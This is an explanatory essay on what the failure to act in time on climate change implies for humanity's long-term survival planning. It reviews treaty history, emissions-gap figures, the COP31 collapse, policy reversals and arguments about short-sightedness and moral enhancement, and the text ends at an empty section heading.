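# What the failure to act in time on climate change implies for planning humanity's long-term survival

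## What is the argument from climate change to human survival?

Climate change is the long-term warming that people cause by adding heat-trapping gases, chiefly carbon dioxide, to the air through activities such as burning coal, oil and gas and clearing forests. Governments have had public warning of it for decades. In 1988, delegates to a conference in Toronto ranked its risks second only to a global nuclear war, according to *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023). States have since signed treaties and set temperature limits, yet *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, with emissions at a record high.

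Some writers argue that if states could not act together in time on climate change, a danger scientists described so early, there is little reason to expect them to do so for a nuclear war, an engineered disease or another event that could wipe out humanity.

### The basic terms

A collective response is action on a shared danger that works only if many states or groups take part. On a small scale, a town in a drought can make its water last until autumn if ten thousand households take shorter showers, but not if only one does.

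A global public good benefits every country, including those that didn't help pay for it. A street lamp is a local example, because everybody can walk home by its light even if only a few residents paid for it. A stable climate is a global public good, so countries are tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay.

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that severely damages human welfare worldwide, even if humanity could later recover. Covid-19 is the closest familiar example, though writers on the subject mostly mean something far worse. Existential risk is the chance of an event from which humanity could never recover, either because it causes extinction or because it permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects.

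Survival planning is preparation to keep humanity alive and able to recover over centuries or longer. A family does something similar when it installs a smoke alarm, buys insurance and leaves copies of important documents with a relative. The most ambitious planners aim for existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

### Why lost time does not come back

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so warming depends on the total that people have ever emitted, and a year of lower emissions slows warming without reversing it. According to the *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, people can stop warming at a given level only if they limit that total and reach at least net zero, the point at which they add no more carbon dioxide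 than they remove. Warming rises almost linearly with total emissions, and the IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If emissions stay at the 2025 rate of roughly 43 billion tonnes a year, they will add about 0.2°C in a decade.

Delay also means that emissions must fall faster. Suppose a temperature limit allows ten more years of emissions at the current rate. Countries that start at once and cut in a straight line have twenty years to reach zero, since their emissions over that time average half the current rate. If they first continue at the current rate for five years, they use half the allowance and then have only ten years to reach zero. Each year of waiting takes two years off the time available for the cuts. For 1.5°C, the stricter limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, Forster and colleagues estimate that about three years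 of emissions remained at the start of 2026.

Later generations could in principle remove carbon dioxide from the air, but Kemp thinks doing so on a large scale within decades would take an enormous effort, and some of the damage would remain anyway. Seas keep rising for millennia after the air stops warming. The IPCC expects them to rise by about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C and by 19 to 22 metres if it stops at 5°C, though it has low confidence in these figures.

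### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Despite decades of warning, the collective response to climate change has been far too weak.
2. The causes of that weakness are general. They are not peculiar to climate change, and they would hamper the response to other global dangers.
3. Survival planning needs collective responses at least as demanding as the one that climate change called for.
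4. So survival planning cannot rely on such responses.

Someone could accept any one of the premises and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each. The claim that the world's response has been far too weak depends on how that response compares with the goals governments set and with what would have happened if they had done nothing.

Whether the causes of the failure to act in time on climate change would also hinder action on other dangers depends on what those causes were. People and elections may be too short-sighted for slow threats, and each country may hold back because others might not act. Companies and political groups also delayed action and spread doubt. Short-sightedness would presumably affect how humanity responds to other dangers, but an asteroid threat might not prompt anything like the campaign by fossil-fuel producers.

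The claim about what survival planning needs raises three questions. When have countries dealt with a global danger together, and what did they have to do? Does the climate record predict the response to other catastrophes? What can survival planning depend on if worldwide cooperation is unreliable? If a few states, or even one, could handle some of the worst dangers, the climate record would matter much less in planning for those dangers.

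The argument concludes that planners cannot rely on collective responses, even if such responses sometimes happen. Suppose that humanity needs ten of them over some long period, and that each has an independent 90 per cent chance of success. All ten would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. A civilisation could therefore be fairly good at cooperating and still not good enough to stake its existence on it. The climate record is a reason to lower the estimated chance of success, but how far depends almost entirely on whether the causes of the failure to act on climate change would also affect responses to other threats, because otherwise the record is a single case.

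The argument does not depend on climate change itself threatening extinction, a point on which specialists disagree. Kemp reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, and that another philosopher, William MacAskill, finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse. Kemp finds both assessments unconvincing. Ord defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's long-term potential, and Kemp objects that what counts as our potential depends on one's values. Kemp also points out that nobody has produced a comprehensive scientific assessment of the question.

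The argument can proceed whoever is right. Office workers who ignore the alarm during a small kitchen fire give some evidence of how they would behave in a large one. But the milder the danger, the more a slow response looks like an ordinary choice of priorities, and the less we can learn from it about what people would do if their survival were plainly at stake. So if Ord's low figure is right, the evidence from climate change is slightly weaker.

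### Three ways failure could matter

In the numbered argument, the climate record is evidence that states are unable to cooperate. It would still be evidence of this if somebody invented a cheap machine tomorrow that removed all the surplus carbon dioxide from the air, because the machine would not make those states any better at cooperating.

Failure to act on climate change also does damage that could leave later generations weaker when another catastrophe arrives. This would be true even if the causes of the failure were unique to climate. Kemp notes that droughts and fairly minor shifts in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of kingdoms and empires, while many others came through similar stress. The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two comparable droughts. It managed the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis,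 when warfare and inequality had already divided the city. If that pattern carries over, the effect of warming on a society depends heavily on the society's condition beforehand, and a society strained by warming is less able to withstand the next shock.

If governments fail to cut emissions or remove greenhouse gases from the air, they could spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would link dangers more directly, because if a nuclear war or severe pandemic halted the spraying, warming that would otherwise take decades would come within years, on top of the original disaster. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how likely such chains of events are, and Kemp describes the whole subject of cascading risks as lying under a fog of uncertainty.

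The remaining danger is that the argument can encourage fatalism, whether or not its premises hold. People who conclude that humanity cannot act may stop trying, which helps make the conclusion true. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the World Economic Forum (2024) in Davos that in the face of climate chaos and unregulated artificial intelligence "we seem powerless to act". He was pressing for deep reforms of global governance, but a listener could easily remember only the powerlessness.

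There is little evidence for the worry about fatalism. Radiolab's *In The Dust Of This Planet* (2014), an American radio programme about the fashion for nihilism, linked the gloomy mood of the time to scientists' growing doubts that anyone would stop the warming. The presenter, Jad Abumrad, cited a newspaper poll in which 76 per cent of adults lacked confidence that the future would be brighter than the past. The poll does not show that the failure to act on climate change caused the gloom, or that gloomy people do less. The programme's guests traced fashionable nihilism back through punk and Dada to a Russian novel of 1862.

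### Who has made the argument

The programme also included a remark by David Victor that later writers on survival picked up. Victor, a professor of international relations at the University of California, San Diego, had helped to write the IPCC's new report on cutting emissions. According to the report, the right technologies and international agreements could still stop warming at 2°C, but Victor said the necessary actions were "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet".

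That autumn, Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel published a comment in *Nature* urging governments to drop the 2°C goal. Their objection clarified what counted as heroic. As National Geographic summarised it, the models that still reached the goal assumed such things as immediate global cooperation or the sudden, wide availability of new technologies. In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) replied that their arguments "don't hold water", pointing to the IPCC's central estimate that meeting the goal would slow economic growth by only 0.06 of a percentage point a year.

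Victor replied in The New York Times' *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) that this figure came from just 14 model runs in which practically every country cooperates at once and every technology spreads as it should. Real-world obstacles raised the cost up to threefold, and probably more. Many of the models also relied on power stations that would burn plants and bury the resulting carbon dioxide, and Victor counted no such stations in existence.

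Rahmstorf and Victor were partly answering different questions. Rahmstorf's figure is what success would cost if countries cooperated, and Victor doubted that they would. Victor's doubt matters more for survival planning, because a low cost helps little if nobody can get countries to cooperate.

Still, Victor was talking about one temperature goal, not judging the species. In UC San Diego's *Professor David Victor on climate change*, an interview before the Paris conference, Victor advised planning for a much warmer world. In the longer reply to critics, Victor blamed nearly two decades of wasted time on a bad model of treaty-making, with binding targets negotiated from the top down, and wanted better institutions. That diagnosis fits poorly with the larger argument, because if a poor design caused much of the failure, a better design might prevent the next one.

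Luke Muehlhauser applied Victor's remark to human survival in October 2014, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* opens with Victor's words and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer system that could do the jobs people do. Muehlhauser thought that keeping a self-improving AGI under control would also take actions too heroic to expect any time soon. He called whatever was lacking "civilizational competence" and deliberately left open what exactly that was, noting that Victor had done the same.

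The post separates the question of how hard the task is, and in what ways, from whether civilisation will be competent enough to handle that kind of task when it arrives. Muehlhauser observed that people usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures, but might get only a few attempts at this. His favourite example on competence was organ donation. Countries can greatly raise donation rates by enrolling everyone who does not opt out, but most had not bothered to do so.

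Donation rules are an odd example to pair with climate change, because a country can change them alone and keep the benefit. Free-riding therefore cannot explain the failure to change them. At most, the example is evidence that societies are slow to act in general, which is a different problem from being unable to cooperate.

Muehlhauser did not think the matter settled, and guessed that settling it would take at least a book. He gave two counterexamples to his own pessimism. The world had avoided all-out nuclear war, if only barely, and it had dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. His practical advice was that a civilisation poorly suited to a task should "start earlier, try harder, spend more" rather than give up, just as a short person who wants to play professional basketball has to put in more work than a tall one.

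Adam Day, of the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, approaches the question through diplomacy. His *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System* (2024) begins with COP28, the UN climate conference held in Dubai in late 2023, as a reminder that vested interests can block bold action. The Club of Rome's *COP28 did not deliver; we need better global governance and brave leadership* (2023) reports that more than 2,500 lobbyists were there. Over 100 countries had called for an end to the fossil-fuel era, but the final text referred only to "transitioning" away from those fuels, though it did include a tripling of renewable energy.

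Day moves within a few lines from Dubai to existential risk and Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that a catastrophe ends humanity within a century. Day links the two with a list of human shortcomings. People favour the present over the future. They judge risks by what they have lived through, and cannot feel that one harm is a thousand times worse than another, even when it is. They wait for a scientific consensus that may take decades to form, and they rush from each crisis to the next. Day then treats humanity's survival as a global public good, which invites free-riding, and concludes that reliance on collective action is "just not good enough". The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had earlier blamed human nature in a similar way.

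The argument has a gap here. Lobbyists defend an industry's profits for reasons other than a failure of imagination, and they would continue even if every voter stopped being short-sighted. Day's opening example therefore supports a somewhat different explanation from the one the rest of the note develops, and the two explanations differ in how far they apply to other dangers.

Day's remedy is to "human-proof" global governance by designing institutions that work around known human weaknesses. The note's examples of successful design include hotels that save electricity by making guests put their key in a slot to turn on the lights, and the opt-out box for organ donors that some governments had by then put on their driving-licence forms. The proposals for global governance include early-warning systems that flag a country's emissions when they cross a red line, and a reference to the rights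 of future generations in a UN pact. States would have to agree on some of these proposals, and Day admits that they had found even a modest UN platform for emergencies contentious.

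## How badly has the world responded to climate change?

People released nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025 as in 1979, when scientists were already giving governments clear warnings. Emissions would probably have risen even further if nobody had acted, so the increase alone may not be enough to show that the response has been far too weak.

### From the first warnings to Paris

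In February 1979, scientists at the first World Climate Conference in Geneva appealed to governments to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes in climate. That summer, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The IPCC's best estimate is still 3°C. Verner Suomi, who wrote the foreword to the panel's report, pointed out that the oceans would slow the visible warming, so that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

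Politicians took up the subject in 1988. In June James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the warming was not a natural fluctuation. Days later delegates at a conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth from their 1988 level by 2005. Emissions had instead risen by about a third by then.

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and they still meet under it every year. They promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but faced no penalty if they missed the target.

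The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits. It required industrialised countries to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for China, India and other developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on such terms, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, partly because the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had lowered emissions there before anyone signed it.

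In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover all the large emitters. A small group of leaders drafted a short accord with a 2°C limit, but the conference took note of it without adopting it. Governments reached the Paris Agreement in 2015 partly because it required less of them. Each country writes its own pledge and updates it every five years, and nobody can penalise a country that misses it. Together the pledges are supposed to hold warming well below 2°C, while countries try for 1.5°C.

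The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists that keeps accounts of carbon, gives roughly these emissions for each stage:

| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Geneva conference, Charney report | 20 |
| 1988 | Toronto conference | 22 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 22.5 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen conference | 31.5 |
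| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35.5 |
| 2025 | Last full year before COP31 | 38 |

The near-standstill between 1988 and 1992 owes more to the breakdown of the Soviet economy than to anything agreed in Toronto or Rio.

In 2021, carbon dioxide emissions were 60 per cent above their 1990 level. The harm is greater than that figure suggests, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. More than half of all the carbon dioxide that people have ever released from fossil fuels has been emitted since 1990, when governments were already preparing a treaty. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examines nine areas for reasons for this failure, from the fossil-fuel industry and geopolitics to economic modelling and people's ways of life. It concludes that power, including the power of vested interests, played a central part in all of them.

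Emissions kept growing despite the treaties, but that is only weak evidence of how fast they would have grown without them. Much of the steep rise after 2000 came from China's industrial boom, which few negotiators had foreseen in 1992 and which lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

### The emissions gap in 2026

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions that pledges or policies would produce and those that a temperature goal allows. According to its *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), people released 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. This is more than the fossil-fuel figure because it includes emissions from clearing forests, as well as methane and other gases, each counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

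The total was about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Emissions from coal, oil and gas rose, but a fall in emissions from land use offset the increase, partly because 2025 had fewer wildfires. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, warned against declaring victory based on a figure that varies from year to year.

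Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If countries carried out their latest pledges in full, the figure would be 2.6°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*.

UNEP also stopped measuring the gap against pathways on which warming never exceeds the 1.5°C limit by more than 0.1°C, which it now considers out of reach. It now uses the pathway with the lowest overshoot it still thinks feasible. An overshoot is a period in which warming exceeds a limit before people bring it back down. On this pathway, warming probably peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to about eight years of emissions at the present rate, and UNEP is not sure they can.

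The new benchmark makes the gap look smaller. If countries kept all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign support, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one. Rogelj insists that this is not a sign of progress, since the gap shrank only because the benchmark got worse.

Emissions in 2035 have to be 45 per cent below their 2025 level. If they fall by the same proportion every year, that requires a cut of about 5.8 per cent a year (UNEP's own average is 5.7). The pledges amount to a cut of 11 to 15 per cent over the same ten years, or 1.2 to 1.6 per cent a year. Countries are therefore promising to cut emissions at between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the necessary rate, and many of them still lack the policies to do even that.

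Fossil-fuel emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded aircraft and closed factories. The pathway requires a slightly larger fall every year for a decade, though people would achieve this by replacing equipment and protecting forests rather than by staying at home.

If countries keep their pledges until 2030, which would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent, and only then aim for the 2035 level, they would have to cut emissions by about 10 per cent a year for five years. Even then, their total emissions over the period would be higher than the pathway allows.

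Something like this has already happened. Under the old benchmark, countries would have cut emissions by 5.0 per cent a year starting in 2019, and warming would have peaked at about 1.6°C. Countries now have to cut faster than that, and warming will still peak higher. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, as saying, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions."

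### How COP31 ended

A month later, governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31. The conference ended on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. It ran two days over, a record, according to Al-Monitor's *Dismay as chaotic UN climate talks collapse without a deal* (2026). Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) reported that no UN climate conference had failed in this way since Copenhagen.

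The joint presidency, Turkey and Australia, had proposed an "Antalya pact". *COP31* (2026), by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, notes that the pact lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or to raising climate finance, the money that helps poorer countries cut emissions and cope with warming. The EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026) reported in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* that the opponents thought the pact too weak to advance the fight against warming.

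The participants disagree about who was to blame for the deadlock. Inquisitr, citing The New York Times, reports that a group of oil producers, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, blocked references to fossil fuels in the final text. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the presidency who said that Turkey had offered three compromise texts and that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but that the EU had then raised objections about trade. The EU said it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

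Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blamed the EU for the pact's collapse. In a report for the network, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They say the EU claimed that 130 countries supported a "roadmap" for that transition, but that the groups that did not support it had more than 100 members. The two figures cannot both be right, because the convention has fewer than 200 members. They also say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its poor offer on finance, and that one delegate called the EU hypocritical for seeking African gas while demanding an end to fossil fuels. Much of this comes from unnamed sources.

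Fossil fuels are the main sticking point in all these accounts, which differ over whether to blame the countries that rejected wording on them or those that wouldn't proceed without it. Because the conference decides by consensus, either side could block the pact, so the failure can't be clearly attributed to one of them.

The delegates did settle other business, and the presidency counted 36 agreed items. They approved rules for two years of work on climate finance and guidance on international carbon markets. They gave three more years to a programme that helps workers and communities through the move to clean energy. They also reviewed the fund that pays for climate damage, which had received 176 requests totalling about $2.8 billion. Carbon Brief reports that, outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity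 by 2035.

But Chatterjee and Kung list the programme for faster emissions cuts and the guidance on what national pledges should contain among the items without consensus. Both go automatically onto the agenda of the next conference, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. Apart from carbon markets, governments agreed mostly on how to pay for the transition and adapt to warming, and postponed the items most directly about reducing warming.

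Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) reports that some people saw hope in the collapse because they thought no deal might be better than a bad one. Copenhagen also looked like a disaster in 2009, yet its 2°C limit and voluntary pledges reappeared in the Paris Agreement six years later. In any case, a pact of this sort doesn't bind any country to a particular emissions cut. The collapse is good evidence that governments cannot agree about fossil fuels, but UNEP's figures are a better guide to what they are doing about emissions.

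### Policies that do not last

A government can also abandon a commitment it has made. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and renounced it in 2001. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Donald Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which a country can leave one year after giving formal notice.

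The United States has also reversed climate policies at home. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power that it had extended three years before. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court. Other countries have backed out of climate commitments too. Canada pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, and Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it.

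Before the latest American reversal, Paul Edwards, a Stanford historian of climate science, argued in *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* (2023) that climate policy is always reversible. Major reversals had already occurred, and Edwards saw a substantial likelihood that large emitters would reverse course again, so that greenhouse gases would keep building up. Warming could also cross tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet keeps going by itself. If that happened, and the climate proved as sensitive to greenhouse gases as the high end of the IPCC's estimates, Edwards argued that climate change could threaten civilisation within two or three centuries.

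Edwards also thought that attention to international treaties hides the many other levels of government that have to act. Progress in renewable energy was a hopeful sign, but Edwards still saw a high chance that present institutions would fail to prevent catastrophic climate change.

The further reversals that were forecast have happened, but their effect on the temperature is smaller than the headlines might suggest. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that, in UNEP's 2025 assessment, the American exit and the accompanying policies added about 0.1°C to projected warming. UNEP also thought that lower emissions in other countries would probably outweigh the American reversals in the coming years, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming* reported. A year later, warming still reached 2.1°C in the most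 optimistic case, where every country keeps its pledges and its promises of net zero. Rogelj reports that this is higher than in the previous assessment, mainly because of the American rollbacks.

If policy is always reversible, so is its repeal, as the United States showed when it rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021. But the carbon dioxide that people emit before a policy is restored stays in the air. A wind farm built with a subsidy, however, keeps running after the subsidy ends. A reversal therefore does the least harm where the policy has already produced something durable, and the most where protection lasts only as long as governments keep choosing it. Edwards's point applies especially to survival planning, because a precaution that must stay in force for centuries gives many governments the chance to drop it.

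### The case for partial success

Emissions are still rising over the long run, but more slowly. They grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to the UNEP figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit without 'overshoot'* (2026). If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 5 billion tonnes, or roughly 9 per cent, higher in 2025.

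Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. UNEP counts 63 countries that lowered their emissions over the decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while the other 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion tonnes.

Policy did not cause all of this. Economies grow at different speeds, industries move, and solar panels have become so cheap, partly because of subsidies, that some people now buy them without caring about the climate. To find out what policy did, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

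In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), Eskander and Fankhauser estimated how emissions changed after each new climate law in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, allowing for other influences. A law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by about 0.8 per cent during its first three years and by about 1.8 per cent after that. Together, the laws prevented 5.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2016, more than the United States emitted that year. These estimates may be biased because countries that pass climate laws may differ from the rest in ways that no statistical adjustment fully removes.

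Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues applied a stricter test in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024). They searched the emissions records of 41 countries for sudden, large drops that comparable countries did not share, then checked which policies governments had introduced at about that time. They identified 63 successful interventions among about 1,500 policies adopted between 1998 and 2022. Together, these interventions cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most combined several measures, such as a carbon price with a regulation or a subsidy.

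The large difference between the two results comes partly from the methods. Stechemesser and colleagues could detect only abrupt drops, so they would miss a law that trims emissions slightly every year. Eskander and Fankhauser could detect such gradual effects but had to rely more on their model. The two studies are good evidence that climate policy has reduced emissions, but by far less than the goals require. The required 45 per cent cut from the 2025 level is about 26 billion tonnes a year, more than four times the larger estimate.

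Temperature projections are the other main evidence for optimism, but they are easy to misread. Some assume that governments only keep their current policies, while others assume that they carry out their pledges. Comparing an old projection based on current policies with a new one based on pledges exaggerates progress.

*New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a UNEP release reprinted by Tạp chí Môi trường, reports that when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C even if they kept their pledges. On the same assumption, its projection was 2.6 to 2.8°C in 2024, 2.3 to 2.5°C in 2025 and 2.6°C in 2026. The pledges have thus lowered projected warming by 0.4 to 0.9°C since Paris, but the latest projection was higher than the one before. Under current policies, UNEP's projection was 3.1°C in 2024 and 2.8°C in both 2025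 and 2026.

Even the improvement in projected warming between 2024 and 2025 was smaller than it appeared. According to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of it, the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C, and the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

Governments' success in meeting their pledges is also a poor measure, because the Paris rules allow a country to meet its pledge by promising very little. UNEP found in 2025 that seven members of the G20 group of large economies would probably meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and that nine would fall short, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Rogelj observes that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver anyway.

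Still, half a degree or more of avoided warming would be a real achievement, if it lasts. UNEP says every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, ocean currents and coral reefs.

### Failure by which yardstick?

The response to climate change has been a partial success, in that emissions and projected warming are both lower than they would have been if nobody had acted. These reductions are evidence that humanity can act on a slow-moving threat.

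Governments' own goals are a harder test, and a fairer one for the survival argument, because governments chose them knowing the scientific warnings. Governments are off course even for the weaker limit of 2°C. UNEP estimates that the world needs to cut emissions by 24 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or about 2.7 per cent a year, to stay below 2°C. The pledges would achieve roughly half of that, and current policies less. This weakens the objection that 1.5°C was always more of an aspiration than a plan, and that missing it shows only that diplomats are bad at choosing targets. Victor made a similar complaint about the 2°C goal.

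Warming stops only when emissions reach net zero, and after more than three decades of treaties, emissions have not clearly begun to fall. The response counts as a failure against both the limits that governments set in Paris and the net-zero emissions needed to stop warming at all.

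## Are people and elections too short-sighted for slow threats?

If evolution left people indifferent to harm that is decades away, and voters punish politicians who take it seriously, that would largely explain the weak response to climate change. The same indifference and electoral pressure would also affect how people deal with every other slow-moving threat, meaning a danger whose harm builds over decades with no single moment that forces a decision. No other explanation of the weak climate response would apply to so many dangers.

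### Minds made for small groups

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, an article condensing their book of the same title, trace the problem to the small groups in which humans evolved. For most of the species' 150,000 years or so, people lived in groups of no more than about 150. It was much easier to hurt people than to help them, since almost anyone can kill but few can save a life, and people's moral habits developed to suit these conditions. They feel worse about causing harm than about failing to do good, and they feel responsible mainly for outcomes they can see they caused. They sympathise with a small circle, mistrust strangers and care far more about the near future than the distant one.

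Technology has since allowed people to affect the whole planet and later centuries, but their habits have stayed much the same. By the standards of a village, a driver does nothing wrong, because their car adds an undetectable amount to the carbon dioxide from billions of other people, and most of the harm falls on those who live far away or have not been born.

Savulescu and Persson compare the situation to that of herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who grazes fewer cattle to save the grass gains nothing if his neighbours' cattle eat it instead, so holding back makes sense only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. As the group grows, its members trust one another less, cheats become harder to catch, and each member does too little damage to feel ashamed of it.

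Goodwill is therefore not enough, and governments would have to impose the sacrifices by law. Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracies will do so, because a leader who passed measures tough enough to work would probably lose the next election.

Savulescu and Persson also argue that the jury theorem, a common defence of democracy, counts against it on climate policy. According to the theorem, if voters decide independently and each is slightly more likely than not to choose correctly, a large electorate will almost certainly choose correctly. With 10,000 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 49 per cent of the time. Savulescu and Persson think voters are right less than half the time on climate policy because they favour the near future and their own circle, in which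 case a large electorate will almost certainly choose badly. The argument depends on voters being right less than half the time, but they offer no measurement of this.

Savulescu and Persson propose moral enhancement, which means strengthening people's motivation to act well. Moral education is one method, but they think it has had only modest success in two thousand years. They want scientists to look for biological methods as well, such as drugs or genetic changes. Rueda (2020), in *Climate Change, Moral Bioenhancement and the Ultimate Mostropic*, explains that they mainly want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and that they want to keep liberal democracy. They admit that the research has barely begun and may never succeed. They claim only that humanity is in too much danger to leave the possibility unexplored.

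### Who would run the programme?

The best-known objection is that the argument for moral enhancement defeats itself. Andersson points out in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that the people who design and supervise the enhancement of humanity would have the same moral defects as everyone else. If they write the rules before anyone has been enhanced, the rules will reflect those defects. If they start enhancing people before writing the rules, nobody fit for the job will be in charge. And if some people are already good enough to run the programme, the argument was too pessimistic about human morality.

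Savulescu and Persson anticipated this objection. They accept that morally inept people would have to apply the new techniques, but argue that the situation is desperate enough to justify looking into them anyway. Owen Schaefer gave a better answer in a comment on Andersson's post. He wrote that the argument requires people to be fallible, not bad. They may judge well most of the time and still fail catastrophically now and then, so they could use their usually sound judgement to set up a programme to guard against those failures.

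Schaefer's answer saves the programme but makes it less necessary. If flawed people can make rules in their better moments that restrain them in their worse ones, they can do it with ordinary laws such as a carbon tax, which is much easier to introduce than a drug that increases altruism.

If the drug improves a herdsman's conscience and he grazes fewer cattle, he will lose out to neighbours who have not taken it. A country that enhanced its citizens would likewise lose out to countries that did not, so countries would have to do it together. The remedy therefore requires the same kind of collective response that Savulescu and Persson think people are unfit for.

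Rueda sets aside practical obstacles by imagining a pill that is safe, effective and extremely cheap. He considers a world in which states make everyone take it and another in which people choose for themselves, and finds neither an appealing way to deal with climate change. He thinks Savulescu and Persson put the responsibility in the wrong place and that the solutions have to be mainly political. Another commenter on Andersson's post doubted that better motives would help, because people who cared more about morality might hold more firmly to their own view of the problem. India, for example, tends to see climate change as a matter of justice between former colonies and rich countries, while the United States treats it as a pollution problem.

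*An Unfit Future* (Coyne, 2018) argues that Savulescu and Persson oversimplify the ecological crisis and overlook much of what moral enhancement would put at stake. Coyne also notes that they once wanted to make enhancement obligatory but seem to have dropped the idea by the time they wrote their book.

Most of these objections are to the remedy. If the diagnosis is right but the remedy would not work, humanity is in a worse position than Savulescu and Persson thought.

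### Blaming human nature

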